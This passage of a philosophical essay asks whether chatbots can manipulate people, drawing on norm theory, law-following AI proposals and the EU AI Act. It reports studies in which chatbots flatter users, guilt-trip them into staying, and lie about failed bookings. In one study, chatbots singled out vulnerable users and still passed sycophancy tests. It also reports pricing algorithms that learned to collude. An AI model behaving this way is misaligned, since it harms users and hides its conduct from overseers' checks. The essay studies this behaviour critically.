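Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, defends a version of the answerability condition that doesn't mention remorse. Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people are accountable for what happens, and the model's output counts only if somebody takes it up. To undertake a commitment, one must belong to a practice in which others can challenge what one says, impose sanctions, and withdraw one's entitlements. For Fenoglio, belonging to such a practice is a position and not a skill, so no test of a model's behaviour could show that the model has it, and making the model more capable would bring it no closer to having it.

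If that is right, much of the evidence about whether models can follow norms doesn't bear on claim 3, because being able to follow a norm doesn't make a model bound by it, just as memorizing the golf club's dress code doesn't make the passer-by a member.

But holding a position isn't enough to be bound by a norm either. If the committee elected a horse, it would make no sense to accuse the horse of breaching the dress code. A club can choose whom its rules bind among people who understand them, but it can't bind something that doesn't understand rules at all. Fenoglio can accept this, since the argument only rules out inferring a position from an ability.

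Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position of this kind. For example, every AI shopping agent might need a licence and a deposit, and customers might be able to challenge its statements before a tribunal. The tribunal could sanction the agent by taking money from the deposit, or withdraw its entitlements by suspending the licence. The agent itself might still not bear the consequences, because the money matters to its owner. But if such a scheme could work, claim 3 would depend partly on human institutions, and it could become false without any change in the machines.

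The idea that a community decides who is bound by a norm is less plausible for moral norms than for the rules of a market. Imagine a village where nobody has ever held the landlord to account for mistreating his servants, and where doing so would seem absurd. He still wrongs them. If the community decided who was bound by moral norms, the villagers could have released him from his duties by never mentioning them. A defender of the answerability condition should say that the servants are *entitled* to demand reasons from him, whatever the village thinks. But then the fact that nobody currently treats chatbots as accountable doesn't show whether users are entitled to demand reasons from them.

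### Norms that machines keep up among themselves

Anagnou and Salge, researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, want to find norms among machines without first deciding what minds or duties the machines have, and they borrow their method from research on animals. They argue that researchers who use definitions modelled on human psychology can find norms among machines only where the machines happen to work as people do.

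On their definition, a norm is a regularity in a community's behavior that the members keep up by affecting one another's stakes, and a similar community could have settled on a different regularity. A stake is anything an agent acts as if it cares about. If all the animals in a dry landscape drink at the same waterhole, that is a regularity but not a norm, because the landscape produces it. Driving on the left is a norm, because other drivers make life hard for anyone who drives on the right, and many countries settled on the right instead.

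Anagnou and Salge turn the definition into three tests that researchers could run on any group of agents:

1. Do the agents' choices become more alike?
2. If the agents lose the means of affecting one another's stakes, does the regularity disappear? (If it persists, it can still count as long as the same community kept it up earlier, as people do with norms they have internalised.)
3. If researchers run the system many times under similar conditions, does it settle on different regularities?

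They apply the definition to two published experiments. One adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's work on conformity, in which people often gave a plainly wrong answer because everyone else in the room had given it. Zhu and colleagues gave language models questions that the models answered correctly on their own, along with a transcript in which other participants all gave the same wrong answer. The models often switched to the wrong answer, and did so more often when the majority was larger or the model was less certain.

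Anagnou and Salge conclude that the model's conformity is an "emulated regularity", not a norm. The other participants are only lines of text, so they can't react to what the model does, and nobody is sustaining the conformity. The model learned it from the writings of people who did have to worry about what others thought.

They think the models may nevertheless have something at stake in the behavioural sense. Bito and colleagues had models vote in simulated meetings on questions without a correct answer. In five of the six models, conformity depended on how others might react. It rose, for example, when the ballot carried names or the vote would count in a performance review. A chatbot could therefore have something to lose, if acting as though its reputation mattered were enough for that.

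In the other experiment, Ashery and colleagues had 24 language-model agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten names. They gained 100 points each if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, but the populations reliably settled on a shared name, which varied from run to run. This is a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, although it meets the third criterion only weakly, because the populations favoured some names over others. Anagnou and Salge add that the experimenters supplied the stake by telling the agents to maximise their points, so the result doesn't show what norms models would form from stakes of their own.

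A follow-up by Flint and colleagues found that the result can depend on how many agents there are. For pairs of competing words, they simulated large populations of agents that chose each word as often as the language models did. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word, so the regularity failed the third test. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Dependence on population size may be a sensible result for a science of group behaviour, but it would be odd if a chatbot's duties to the woman who says goodnight could lapse because the company had launched too many other chatbots.

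### Whom does the norm protect?

Pricing algorithms are Anagnou and Salge's clearest example of machines that enforce something on one another. Calvano and colleagues (2020) had reinforcement-learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and if one undercut the others, a temporary price war followed. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied.

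Anagnou and Salge contrast this with the race for speed among trading firms. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round-trip time from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, but no firm can punish another for being fast, so every such market moves towards the same physical limit. The pricing algorithms can punish one another, and they can sustain any of a range of prices.

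Anyone who thinks norms exist only where people assess what machines do has to explain this case, because no person told the algorithms to start price wars or decided which price cuts deserved one. Fenoglio could say that "punishment" is our word for the pattern, and that the algorithms only affect one another's behaviour. Anagnou and Salge would probably not object, since they deliberately leave open what goes on inside the agents.

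The content of the algorithms' norm matters more for claim 1, that manipulating someone involves breaking a norm that binds the manipulator. The norm requires high prices, which the customers pay, and an algorithm that offers them a bargain gets punished. Human cartels work the same way. A cement company that secretly undercuts its partners breaks the cartel's norm, but it does its customers a favour and usually does what the law is meant to encourage. So the fact that a group keeps up a norm doesn't show that its members ought to follow it, and the norm may harm everyone outside the group.

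Suppose companion chatbots from several companies shared a platform and learned to penalise any chatbot that let a user leave the first time they said goodnight. They would have a norm by Anagnou and Salge's definition, and the plea about loneliness would comply with it. Enforcement doesn't guarantee better norms either. Horiguchi and colleagues ran a simulation ten times with language-model agents prompted to be very bold and vengeful. In two of the runs, almost all the agents cheated, and those that punished cheating were themselves punished.

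A norm that protects users would need users among those who maintain it. The definition allows for communities that include both people and machines, so the woman could in principle help maintain a norm against guilt trips by telling the chatbot off or leaving at once. But this works only if the chatbot changes its behaviour in response. Anagnou and Salge warn that language models may answer a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before. Researchers could test this by having users object every time a chatbot pleads with them, and counting how often it pleads the following week.

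If the woman types "Stop trying to make me feel guilty", her objection might even make things worse, because in a system like Chai's any reply from the user can count as engagement.

### Companies, rivers and idols

We hold companies to account through fines and boycotts, although they don't experience anything. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, uses companies to answer Sparrow's earlier argument that machines can't be responsible because they can't suffer punishment. If companies can be answerable without suffering, we need a reason why machines can't.

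In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law did not seem to hold anyone adequately responsible. List suggests that treating the company itself as responsible might have closed this gap in responsibility, with penalties aimed at its assets or operating permits. Similar gaps could arise if AI systems cause harm even though their designers, owners and operators took proper care. List thinks we might defend holding the systems themselves responsible, just as we hold companies responsible. He even describes organised groups as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics.

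The obvious objection is that a company, unlike a machine, has people in it. When a court fines a ferry company, shareholders lose money and directors may lose their jobs. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, notes that punishing an organisation can directly harm the people who make it up, which limits how we may treat it. That limit wouldn't apply to a machine, because nobody is part of it. But fines work on companies partly because someone in the company cares about the money and can change how it operates.

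Courtenage thinks members matter for another reason. A machine's goals and values come from its designers, so it is much like a person whose desires someone else has secretly planted, and we don't hold people in that condition responsible for what they do. Companies also start with a design, but their directors have their own values and can rewrite the company's policies to fit them. Developers can rewrite a machine too, but they aren't parts of it. Courtenage allows a possible exception for a machine whose design is so general that it leaves the machine enough freedom, such as a robot that has to learn for itself how to make people happy.

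On this view, the companion chatbot is more like a victim of manipulation than a manipulator. But Courtenage's argument doesn't support claim 3, because it gives the machine an excuse, and having an excuse is compatible with having broken a norm. If someone spikes a woman's drink and she then drives at sixty in a thirty zone, she breaks the speed limit, though we may not blame her. Something could likewise break the norm against manipulation and have an excellent excuse.

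Erskine's reason for treating machines differently from organisations would support claim 3. Erskine holds that an organisation can bear duties because it can deliberate, reflect on its past conduct and revise its own rules. A machine would have to be able to evaluate and revise its own code, for reasons of its own, and Erskine holds that no current machine can. However, this condition concerns a machine's capacities more than its answerability. It is also demanding, since few people can revise at will the habits their upbringing gave them, even though they can act against them.

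The law has long recognised non-humans that have no members. Shruti Rajagopalan's paper on AI agents, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), lists Hindu idols, rivers and the *waqf*, an Islamic charitable endowment, along with corporations. All of them have operated through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. AI agents act without legal status and sometimes without an identifiable person responsible for them. Rajagopalan argues that making them legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this problem.

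So a non-human can have legal duties without having human members, but so far it has needed a human to respond on its behalf. A legislature could appoint a person to answer for each companion chatbot, and the woman could then demand reasons from that person and get them. But the reasons would be the appointed person's own, and it would be natural to say that the norm binds that person.

### Legal duties without legal rights

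*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that the law should impose duties on AI agents directly. O'Keefe remarks in a separate essay that telling AIs to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to, because the law addresses persons. The paper takes no position on whether AI agents should also become legal persons, who have both rights and duties. Its proposal requires only a new category of "legal actors", which have duties and can perform actions that the law attributes to them.

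The law already protects infants and some rivers while imposing few duties on them, so O'Keefe and colleagues see nothing incoherent in duties without rights. They acknowledge that the historical precedent is slavery, which they firmly reject as a model. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for a better analogy in Spain's entities without legal personality. An estate that no heir has accepted yet, for example, can owe tax, although here too a person has to deal with the tax office on its behalf.

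O'Keefe and colleagues expect people to object that an AI agent is only a tool, and that we blame the stabber rather than the knife. They agree about ordinary knives, but argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Once something can reason about its legal duties and act accordingly, the law may impose them. The law would then bind AI agents, much as joining the club binds the golfer to its rules.

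O'Keefe and colleagues rely more on design than on sanctions. They want the law to require that AI agents be built to obey it, at least where the stakes are high, and they compare this with how the law treats companies. The law grants corporate charters only for lawful purposes, requires directors to watch for violations, and allows courts to dissolve companies that keep offending. They also cite a suggestion by Samir Chopra and Laurence White that authorities could penalize an AI agent itself by disabling it, banning it from paid work or confiscating its assets.

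Someone who accepts the answerability condition may suspect that a duty enforced only through design is really a product standard. A rule that toasters must not catch fire binds the manufacturers, even if it mentions only toasters. O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that an AI agent, unlike a toaster, can consider the rule. They also suggest that courts could use an agent's written reasoning as evidence of what it knew or intended. But that is more like reading a defendant's diary than asking him to explain himself. A law would come closer to making the agent answerable if it let the agent justify its action and made the outcome depend on the justification.

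Many legal duties involve mental states, and critics may say that a machine can't intend anything. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is a serious obstacle, since we might understand an intention as a disposition to pursue a result. If it is, they suggest defining parallel offences for AI agents. An agent could commit deceptive business practice "with an asterisk" if it made a false statement when a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm.

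We could invent manipulation with an asterisk in the same way. The companion chatbot would be guilty of it if a reasonable person in its place would have known that the line about loneliness would make the woman feel bad about leaving. This might be a useful legal category, but it wouldn't establish claim 4, that some machines manipulate people, because manipulation with an asterisk only resembles what Irving did to Tonya.

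O'Keefe rejects a similar shortcut in the law, which says that an AI breaks the law if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. One reason is that AI agents may do things no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once. Another is that the shortcut is useless for laws written only for AI. For example, a law might forbid chatbots, but not people, to say that they will be lonely.

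### Would breaking a law amount to manipulating someone?

Suppose a legislature adopts the proposal and makes it illegal for companion chatbots to use guilt to keep people talking. If the law can bind chatbots, claim 3 is false. The chatbot that pleads with the woman breaks a norm that binds it, and that norm prohibits the kind of influence that seemed manipulative. So it seems claims 1 and 4 can both be true.

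Whether machines can be bound depends on what sort of norm an account of manipulation requires. On the natural reading of Baron's account, a manipulator shows another person less concern than she owes, and she seems to owe it morally. Irving manipulates Tonya when he says that her leaving the party will ruin his evening, although no law forbids such guilt trips. A chatbot could obey or break a statute without owing anyone concern. O'Keefe and colleagues draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, for whom accepting a legal rule means being disposed to guide and judge conduct by it. Someone can accept a rule in this sense without thinking it morally legitimate.

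Laws can create moral duties, though. Driving on the left is not wrong in itself, but it becomes morally wrong once a country requires everyone to drive on the right, because it then endangers people. Drivers already had a moral duty not to endanger others, and the law settled how to fulfil it. In the same way, a statute about farewells could settle what due concern requires of a companion chatbot only if the chatbot already owed its users concern. Otherwise, the statute would give it a legal duty without meeting Baron's condition.

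A definition based on Greenspan's idea of the terms of a relationship would be easier to satisfy. Such terms can come partly from law, as many of a financial adviser's duties to a client do. If the statute made the chatbot a party to the relationship, with duties to the woman, pleading with her would violate the terms and so count as manipulation. But on this definition, the same message sent the night before the statute came into force would not have been manipulation, even if she had stayed up just as long for the same reasons.

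## If the machine broke no norm, did the people behind it?

People call ice treacherous without believing that it has betrayed anyone, and perhaps they call chatbots manipulative in the same way. If so, we can keep claim 1, that manipulating someone involves breaking a norm that binds the manipulator, and claim 3, that norms do not bind machines. We give up only claim 4, that some machines manipulate people, and we can still explain why it seemed true.

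In their edited collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), Jongepier and Klenk report a suggestion from Pepp and colleagues that we might talk as if machines could manipulate us even if they literally can't.

Calling a machine manipulative could be useful in two ways. It can help us predict what the machine will do, which requires only that the machine behave like a manipulator. A woman who has heard that a companion app is manipulative will be ready for a plea when she says goodnight. In the same way, a chess player who says that the computer wants her queen knows which piece to guard, whether or not computers want anything. Calling a machine manipulative can also be shorthand for a complaint about people, as when we call an advertisement dishonest because the people who made it were. This use requires that someone behind the machine did something wrong.

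When people speak loosely, they usually take it back if pressed. The walker will agree that the ice didn't really betray her. But if someone explains to the woman how an app like Chai's picks its replies, she may still say that something manipulated her. She may decide that manipulation doesn't need a manipulator with duties. This isn't conclusive, since people can be wrong about which of their words they are using loosely, but it gives some reason to doubt the comparison with ice.

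### Manipulation-like influence

In *Technological Manipulation and Threats to Meaning in Life*, a chapter of the same collection, Nyholm (2022) adopts Baron's earlier view that manipulativeness is a vice. Nyholm argues that no current technology can have this vice, because people can be responsible for their vices, whereas no current technology can act on moral reasons or be held responsible. But Nyholm also doubts that machines are mere tools, since a self-driving car can travel without anyone steering it, and proposes that some technologies influence people in a "manipulation-like" way.

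Nyholm compares this with emotion. A social robot can copy an affectionate person's facial expressions and behaviour but not the feeling of affection, so its behaviour is only emotion-like. In the same way, a robot can deceive people, pressure them or play on their needs without being a manipulator in the full sense.

We know that the robot's smile has no feeling behind it, and someone who learns this may stop enjoying the smile. But if the woman who said goodnight learns that the plea was only manipulation-like, she finds out that she shouldn't resent the machine, but learns nothing new about why she stayed up.

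Nyholm also suggests that people and machines can manipulate together, even when the machine does most of the manipulating. A military robot may operate on its own for a while, but people designed it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it. Likewise, we could treat Netflix's recommender system as part of Netflix, and say that the company and its system jointly steer viewers into watching another episode. A defender of claim 1 can accept this if one of the people on the team broke a norm. But belonging to a team doesn't itself break a norm, so we still have to ask what the people did wrong.

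### Three designers

Suppose the designer of the companion app instructs the chatbot to make users feel guilty about leaving. She differs from Irving mainly in that she has never met the people she is trying to influence and doesn't know exactly what the chatbot will say to them. A norm-violation account can easily explain her case. She wants users to stay and cares too little about whether they make up their own minds, so she manipulates them through the chatbot.

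Now suppose she gives no such instruction and simply trains the chatbot for engagement. A month later she reads the logs, finds that it has started to plead, and leaves it alone because the engagement figures are good. Commercial pressure makes this plausible. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that developers have little reason to curb this flattery because it drives engagement.

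Baron's account probably covers this designer too, since on that account a manipulator may be reckless about her methods. But many people would say that she let the chatbot manipulate users, not that she manipulated them. A person may be entirely to blame for something she didn't do herself, for example if she leaves her gate open and her dog bites the postman.

This description is awkward for claim 1. The designer seems to have neglected a duty to stop her chatbot from manipulating people, but if chatbots can't manipulate people, there was no manipulation to stop. A defender of claim 1 must therefore describe the duty differently, perhaps as a duty to stop the chatbot from making people feel guilty about leaving. That covers one tactic, but the duty would also have to cover flattery and hints of secrets still to come, while leaving out good jokes. Anyone who drew that line would have come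 close to defining manipulation by machines without mentioning a norm that the machine breaks.

Finally, suppose the designer took proper care. She tested the chatbot in the usual ways and found nothing, and no reasonable person in her position would have expected it to plead. The woman reads the same sentence, feels the same guilt and stays just as long. If manipulation requires breaking a norm, nobody manipulated the woman, because no norm binds the chatbot and the designer kept to the norms that bind her.

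A designer who should have tested the chatbot and didn't has broken a duty of care, and Klenk has described manipulation as negligent influence. But negligence usually explains why someone is to blame for a result, not what kind of act she performed. A builder who forgets to check a balcony may be responsible for an injury, but it would be strange if forgetting to test a chatbot could amount to guilt-tripping someone. Baron's account could cover this designer only if caring too little about users includes not bothering to find out what the chatbot says to them.

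### Could a careful designer miss it?

The case of the careful designer matters mainly if competent people could fail to foresee the pleading. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave some reason to think they could. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot whose makers had already trained it to behave safely. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new ones. The conversations covered personal troubles, travel bookings, risky choices and politics, divided into 28 narrower settings with about 128,000 opening prompts in all.

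The chatbot began to deceive or pressure users within a few rounds, though nobody had told it to. It encouraged users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal. In the travel setting, the user couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic, so for the conversations about personal troubles the researchers made most users prefer good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background, and encouraged their harmful plans while advising everyone else well. A designer who read a hundred of these conversations at random would expect to find about two with vulnerable users.

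The usual precautions could have misled her further. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than before training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference disappeared. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the travel setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking at all.

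This early result comes from models much weaker than today's, in conversations of one or two exchanges. The researchers repeated it with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but never with real users. They also chose what the simulated users would reward, and concede that the setting about risky choices was unrealistic. They cite Wen and colleagues, who found similar effects that same year with real people in lower-stakes tasks. In their farewell audit, De Freitas and colleagues later found pleading in real apps, but they couldn't establish whether training had caused it.

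The experiment also makes ignorance harder to excuse. A designer can read Williams and colleagues before training a chatbot on users' approval. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising language models for people's well-being, describes sycophancy as a "predictable failure mode" of rewarding affirmation. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that earlier launches have given companies ample warning. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after launch, because it was producing Nazi propaganda. A designer may not know which users her chatbot will harm or how, but she can still be at fault, just as a shopkeeper who leaves the floor wet can be at fault without knowing who will slip.

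Williams and colleagues caught the cruder behaviour by having another model read the chatbot's replies in the kinds of conversation it had trained on. Outsiders can't easily do this because they don't have those conversations. So if designers owe users a duty of care, it should include checking what their own training has produced, as well as scores on public tests.

So a designer who trains for engagement can no longer easily claim that pleading was unforeseeable. That excuse is better when the tendency did not come from training for engagement. Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, the late stage that relies on people's rankings of answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this by running three sycophancy tests on released copies of three models from each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate sample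 answers, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

This affects whom we should blame, but it doesn't refute Williams and colleagues. They repeatedly trained models on users' reactions to the models' own replies, and the models learned things that sycophancy tests miss. Yang and colleagues object that the usual explanation blames users' preferences for sycophancy that developers' choice of data may have caused. They recommend dealing with it at every stage of training.

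Developers can more easily make an innocent mistake in choosing training data than in deciding to leave a model's pleading uncorrected. Chai's engineers began with a model trained on novels, in which a character who hears "goodnight" may well beg for another minute. Such a model could plead even if nobody rewarded it for pleading. Developers also can't always check what a model was trained on. Tülu 3's developers built it, one of the three models, on Llama 3.1, whose original training text isn't public.

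Users also disagree about whom to blame for sycophancy. According to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some see it as a side effect of training, many as a business decision to keep people engaged, and others as the fault of users themselves.

### A ban that binds companies

The European Union's AI Act has to deal with manipulative systems without settling any of this. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits a practice if it meets four conditions:

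1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

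The ban applies to both providers and professional users of AI systems. A company that breaks it risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending regulation published in July 2026 added two prohibitions to Article 5, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains, and these have applied since 2 December. The new prohibitions cover apps that make nude images of people and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The amendments leave the article's ban on manipulation in place.

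According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", even though the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have intended the manipulation. The guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A system might pick up manipulative techniques because its training data contains many examples of them, or because they earn good ratings from people. The companion chatbot might have learned to plead in either of these ways.

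A guilt trip could fall under the ban even though the woman can see that the chatbot is trying to make her stay. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at subtle influence that people don't notice, but the European Commission says it also covers techniques that people notice and still can't control or resist.

The Act binds companies, as product standards do. It imposes no duties on the chatbot, unlike the proposals to give AI agents legal duties of their own. Yet a company breaches the Act only if the system deploys manipulative techniques, and the Commission says expressly that the system may do so even when the company does not. On this reading, the machine manipulates and the company breaks the norm, whereas claim 1 requires the manipulator to be the one who breaks it.

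A defender of claim 1 can reply that the Act calls a technique manipulative if it would be manipulative for a person to use it. Similarly, a law against deceptive packaging doesn't imply that a box can lie. This is a fair reply, so the Act can't show that machines literally manipulate people. But it does show that lawmakers can prohibit unintended manipulation, or something just like it, without deciding whether norms bind machines.

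If the pleading did enough harm, the Act would cover the designer who asked for it and the one who knew about it, but probably not the careful designer. The Commission says that a system isn't deploying purposefully manipulative techniques if its manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental" and the provider has taken suitable measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. So the law does not require intent, but a company can still defend itself by showing that it took care.

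That defence may not last long. If the careful designer reads the logs, sees the pleading and fails to act, she is in the same position as the designer who knew and did nothing. If manipulation requires a human breach, it begins some time after she reads the logs, even though nothing has changed for the users.

### What the harm threshold leaves out

To decide whether harm is significant, the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But it also insists that the effects on individuals be material and significant in each case. An extra minute on an app is not significant harm, so a chatbot that keeps a million people up for a minute each doesn't meet the threshold, even though together they lose almost two years.

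Companion apps can fall on either side. The Commission's harmful example makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, and the possible results include suicide. Its harmless example is designed to seem human and keeps users more engaged, but doesn't use other manipulative practices likely to harm them seriously. An app that pleads with its users every night, leaving most a little tired and a few miserable, would be hard to classify.

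Krook doubts that the Act will do much about harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot may reinforce someone's low mood over months or years, through conversations that each seem insignificant. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up like this, but it requires a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm, which may be hard to establish when no single reply looks dangerous. Krook adds that telling people they are talking to an AI, which the woman in the farewell example has always known, is no solution, since it doesn't stop them from growing attached and may even make them trust the system more.

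The Act also doesn't give lonely people special protection. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, because anyone may experience it, but that exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

Consumer law may fill part of the gap. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a transactional decision she otherwise wouldn't have taken. It does not require significant harm. An authority would still have to argue that staying on the app or renewing a subscription was a transactional decision.

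A high threshold makes sense in a law with such heavy fines, but it means that breaking the Act can't be what makes influence manipulative. The Commission discusses manipulative and deceptive systems that the Act permits because they are unlikely to do significant harm, such as a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. If this is manipulation, a defender of claim 1 has to find a moral norm that somebody broke, since the company complied with the ban.

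### When everyone has taken care

Even when people are at fault, the fault may not lie with any one person. One team chooses the training text, another builds the reward model, and a third decides to measure success in minutes of use. Each may act sensibly on what it knows. Jongepier and Klenk report that Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt treat manipulation by systems that maximise engagement as an emergent phenomenon that can't be traced to any individual's intentions and is more like collective action.

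Here a defender of claim 1 can appeal to the company's own duties. If nobody had the job of checking how the teams' decisions fitted together, the company was at fault for not assigning that job, even if no employee was at fault. This fits how the law already treats companies, and it probably covers many real cases. But a company may have appointed someone who checked conscientiously and found nothing.

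One could then make the norm stricter, so that perhaps whoever releases a chatbot breaks it if the chatbot guilt-trips anyone, whatever precautions they took. Speed limits work this way, since a driver who speeds because her speedometer is faulty still breaks the limit, however careful she is. This might be a good rule for deciding who should pay compensation, but as part of a definition of manipulation it would make the careful designer a manipulator, which she doesn't seem to be. It also isn't the norm in Baron's account, because someone who did everything she reasonably could for her users hasn't shown them too little concern.

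It is more promising to look for the breach earlier, in the designer's choice of goal. Anyone who trains a chatbot to keep people talking by whatever means work is reckless about how it influences them. On this view, the designer went wrong before the chatbot said anything to anyone. But she would have been just as reckless if the same training had produced harmless jokes, so her recklessness can't distinguish the pleading from the jokes. A defender of claim 1 could require both recklessness in the designer and something objectionable in the reply, but this would still leave out a chatbot that had learned to plead from novels and that nobody had trained for engagement.

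The remaining choice is to accept that nobody manipulates the woman when everyone has taken care. A similar case makes this easier to accept. Suppose Irving remarks in passing that the party will be quieter without Tonya, not knowing how easily she feels guilty, and she stays. The remark has the same effect as a guilt trip, but he hasn't manipulated her. The woman with the companion app might have been similarly unlucky, and she could still demand that the company fix its product.

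The drawback is that she couldn't tell from the conversation, its effect on her, or even how the chatbot came to plead whether anyone had manipulated her. She would have to find out which tests the company ran before it released the app. We sometimes need to know what a person was thinking before we can call him manipulative, but that person is the one who spoke to us. Here the answer would depend on how diligent some engineers who have never heard of her had been.

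## Can manipulation be defined without a norm-breaking manipulator?

If we defined manipulation by what happens to the target, the woman who said goodnight could judge whether the chatbot manipulated her by looking at what its reply did to her, without knowing which tests the company had run. We would have to give up claim 1, that manipulating someone involves breaking a norm that binds the manipulator. The other claims would then be compatible, because the chatbot could manipulate her even if no norm binds it.

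Anne Barnhill and Allen Wood both published definitions of this kind in 2014. Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them, in a way that is typically against her interests or likely to be so in the circumstances. These ideals resemble Noggle's, but the manipulator doesn't have to be trying to lead anyone astray. Wood describes manipulation as influence that gets around or subverts people's rational decision-making, disrupting the ways of choosing that they would endorse if they thought about the matter clearly and without error.

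Both definitions fit Irving's guilt trip. Tonya feels guiltier than she should and loses an hour's sleep, and on reflection she wouldn't want false claims about other people's evenings to determine when she goes home. They also fit the chatbot's reply for the same reasons, since neither definition depends on the influencer's mind or duties.

### Mud and strangers

The definitions are too broad because they say so little about the influencer, as Pepp and colleagues show with two cases. In one, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement. Suppose she steps into the road to avoid it. The mud has given her a false belief that is bad for her, and she wouldn't endorse choosing her route in this way. In the other, Daniel sees a stranger who resembles his former partner. Suppose he is so shaken that he cancels dinner with a friend. The stranger has nothing to do with him, so his feelings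 don't fit the situation, and they have disrupted his choice. But neither the mud nor the stranger manipulates anyone.

Requiring a manipulator to be an agent would exclude the mud but not the stranger, who is an agent bound by norms like anyone else. We could instead require an intention to influence, which would exclude both cases but might also exclude the chatbot.

Pepp and colleagues instead add the condition that behaviour is manipulative only if it occurs partly *because* it tends to have the influence in question. The fact that mud tends to look like cracks doesn't explain why it is on the pavement, nor does the fact that the resemblance tends to upset people explain why the stranger is walking past. The mud would meet the condition if a café owner had noticed that people who step round it end up at his door, and had stopped cleaning the pavement for that reason.

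The condition also separates the companion chatbot from things that only resemble it. The slow clock at Tonya's party keeps guests from leaving, but that isn't why it runs slow. A bug makes the bank's chatbot tell a customer that it will be lonely. Irving, by contrast, uses guilt because guilt tends to work, and a four-year-old sulks because sulking has got her sweets before. We can say that she manipulates her parents without deciding whether she is old enough for norms to bind her.

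Facebook's advertising algorithm also meets the condition, according to Pepp and colleagues. It shows people particular advertisements partly because doing so tends to influence what they do. This doesn't make every advertisement manipulative. An umbrella advertisement may appear on a wet morning because people buy umbrellas then, but it doesn't make anyone's beliefs or desires worse. If the algorithm shows a man loan advertisements late at night because he borrows more rashly when tired, it meets both the condition and the definitions.

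### Why does the chatbot plead?

The farewell example is built to meet the condition, since training favoured the pleading reply because it kept people in the conversation. It is harder to tell whether real apps meet it, because De Freitas and colleagues counted manipulative replies in their audit but did not explain why the apps gave them.

Their other studies make the explanation more plausible. An app can learn how to answer goodbyes only if people say goodbye, and in three collections of earlier chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations contained a farewell. Among the longest conversations, the share was more than half. A further experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether a manipulative farewell works only on people who have a relationship with the chatbot. Half the participants talked to the chatbot for five minutes and half for fifteen, and some in each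 group then got a hint that it had one more thing to say. The hint kept people talking equally well after the shorter conversation, so an app trained on engagement could learn this tactic from brief chats with new users.

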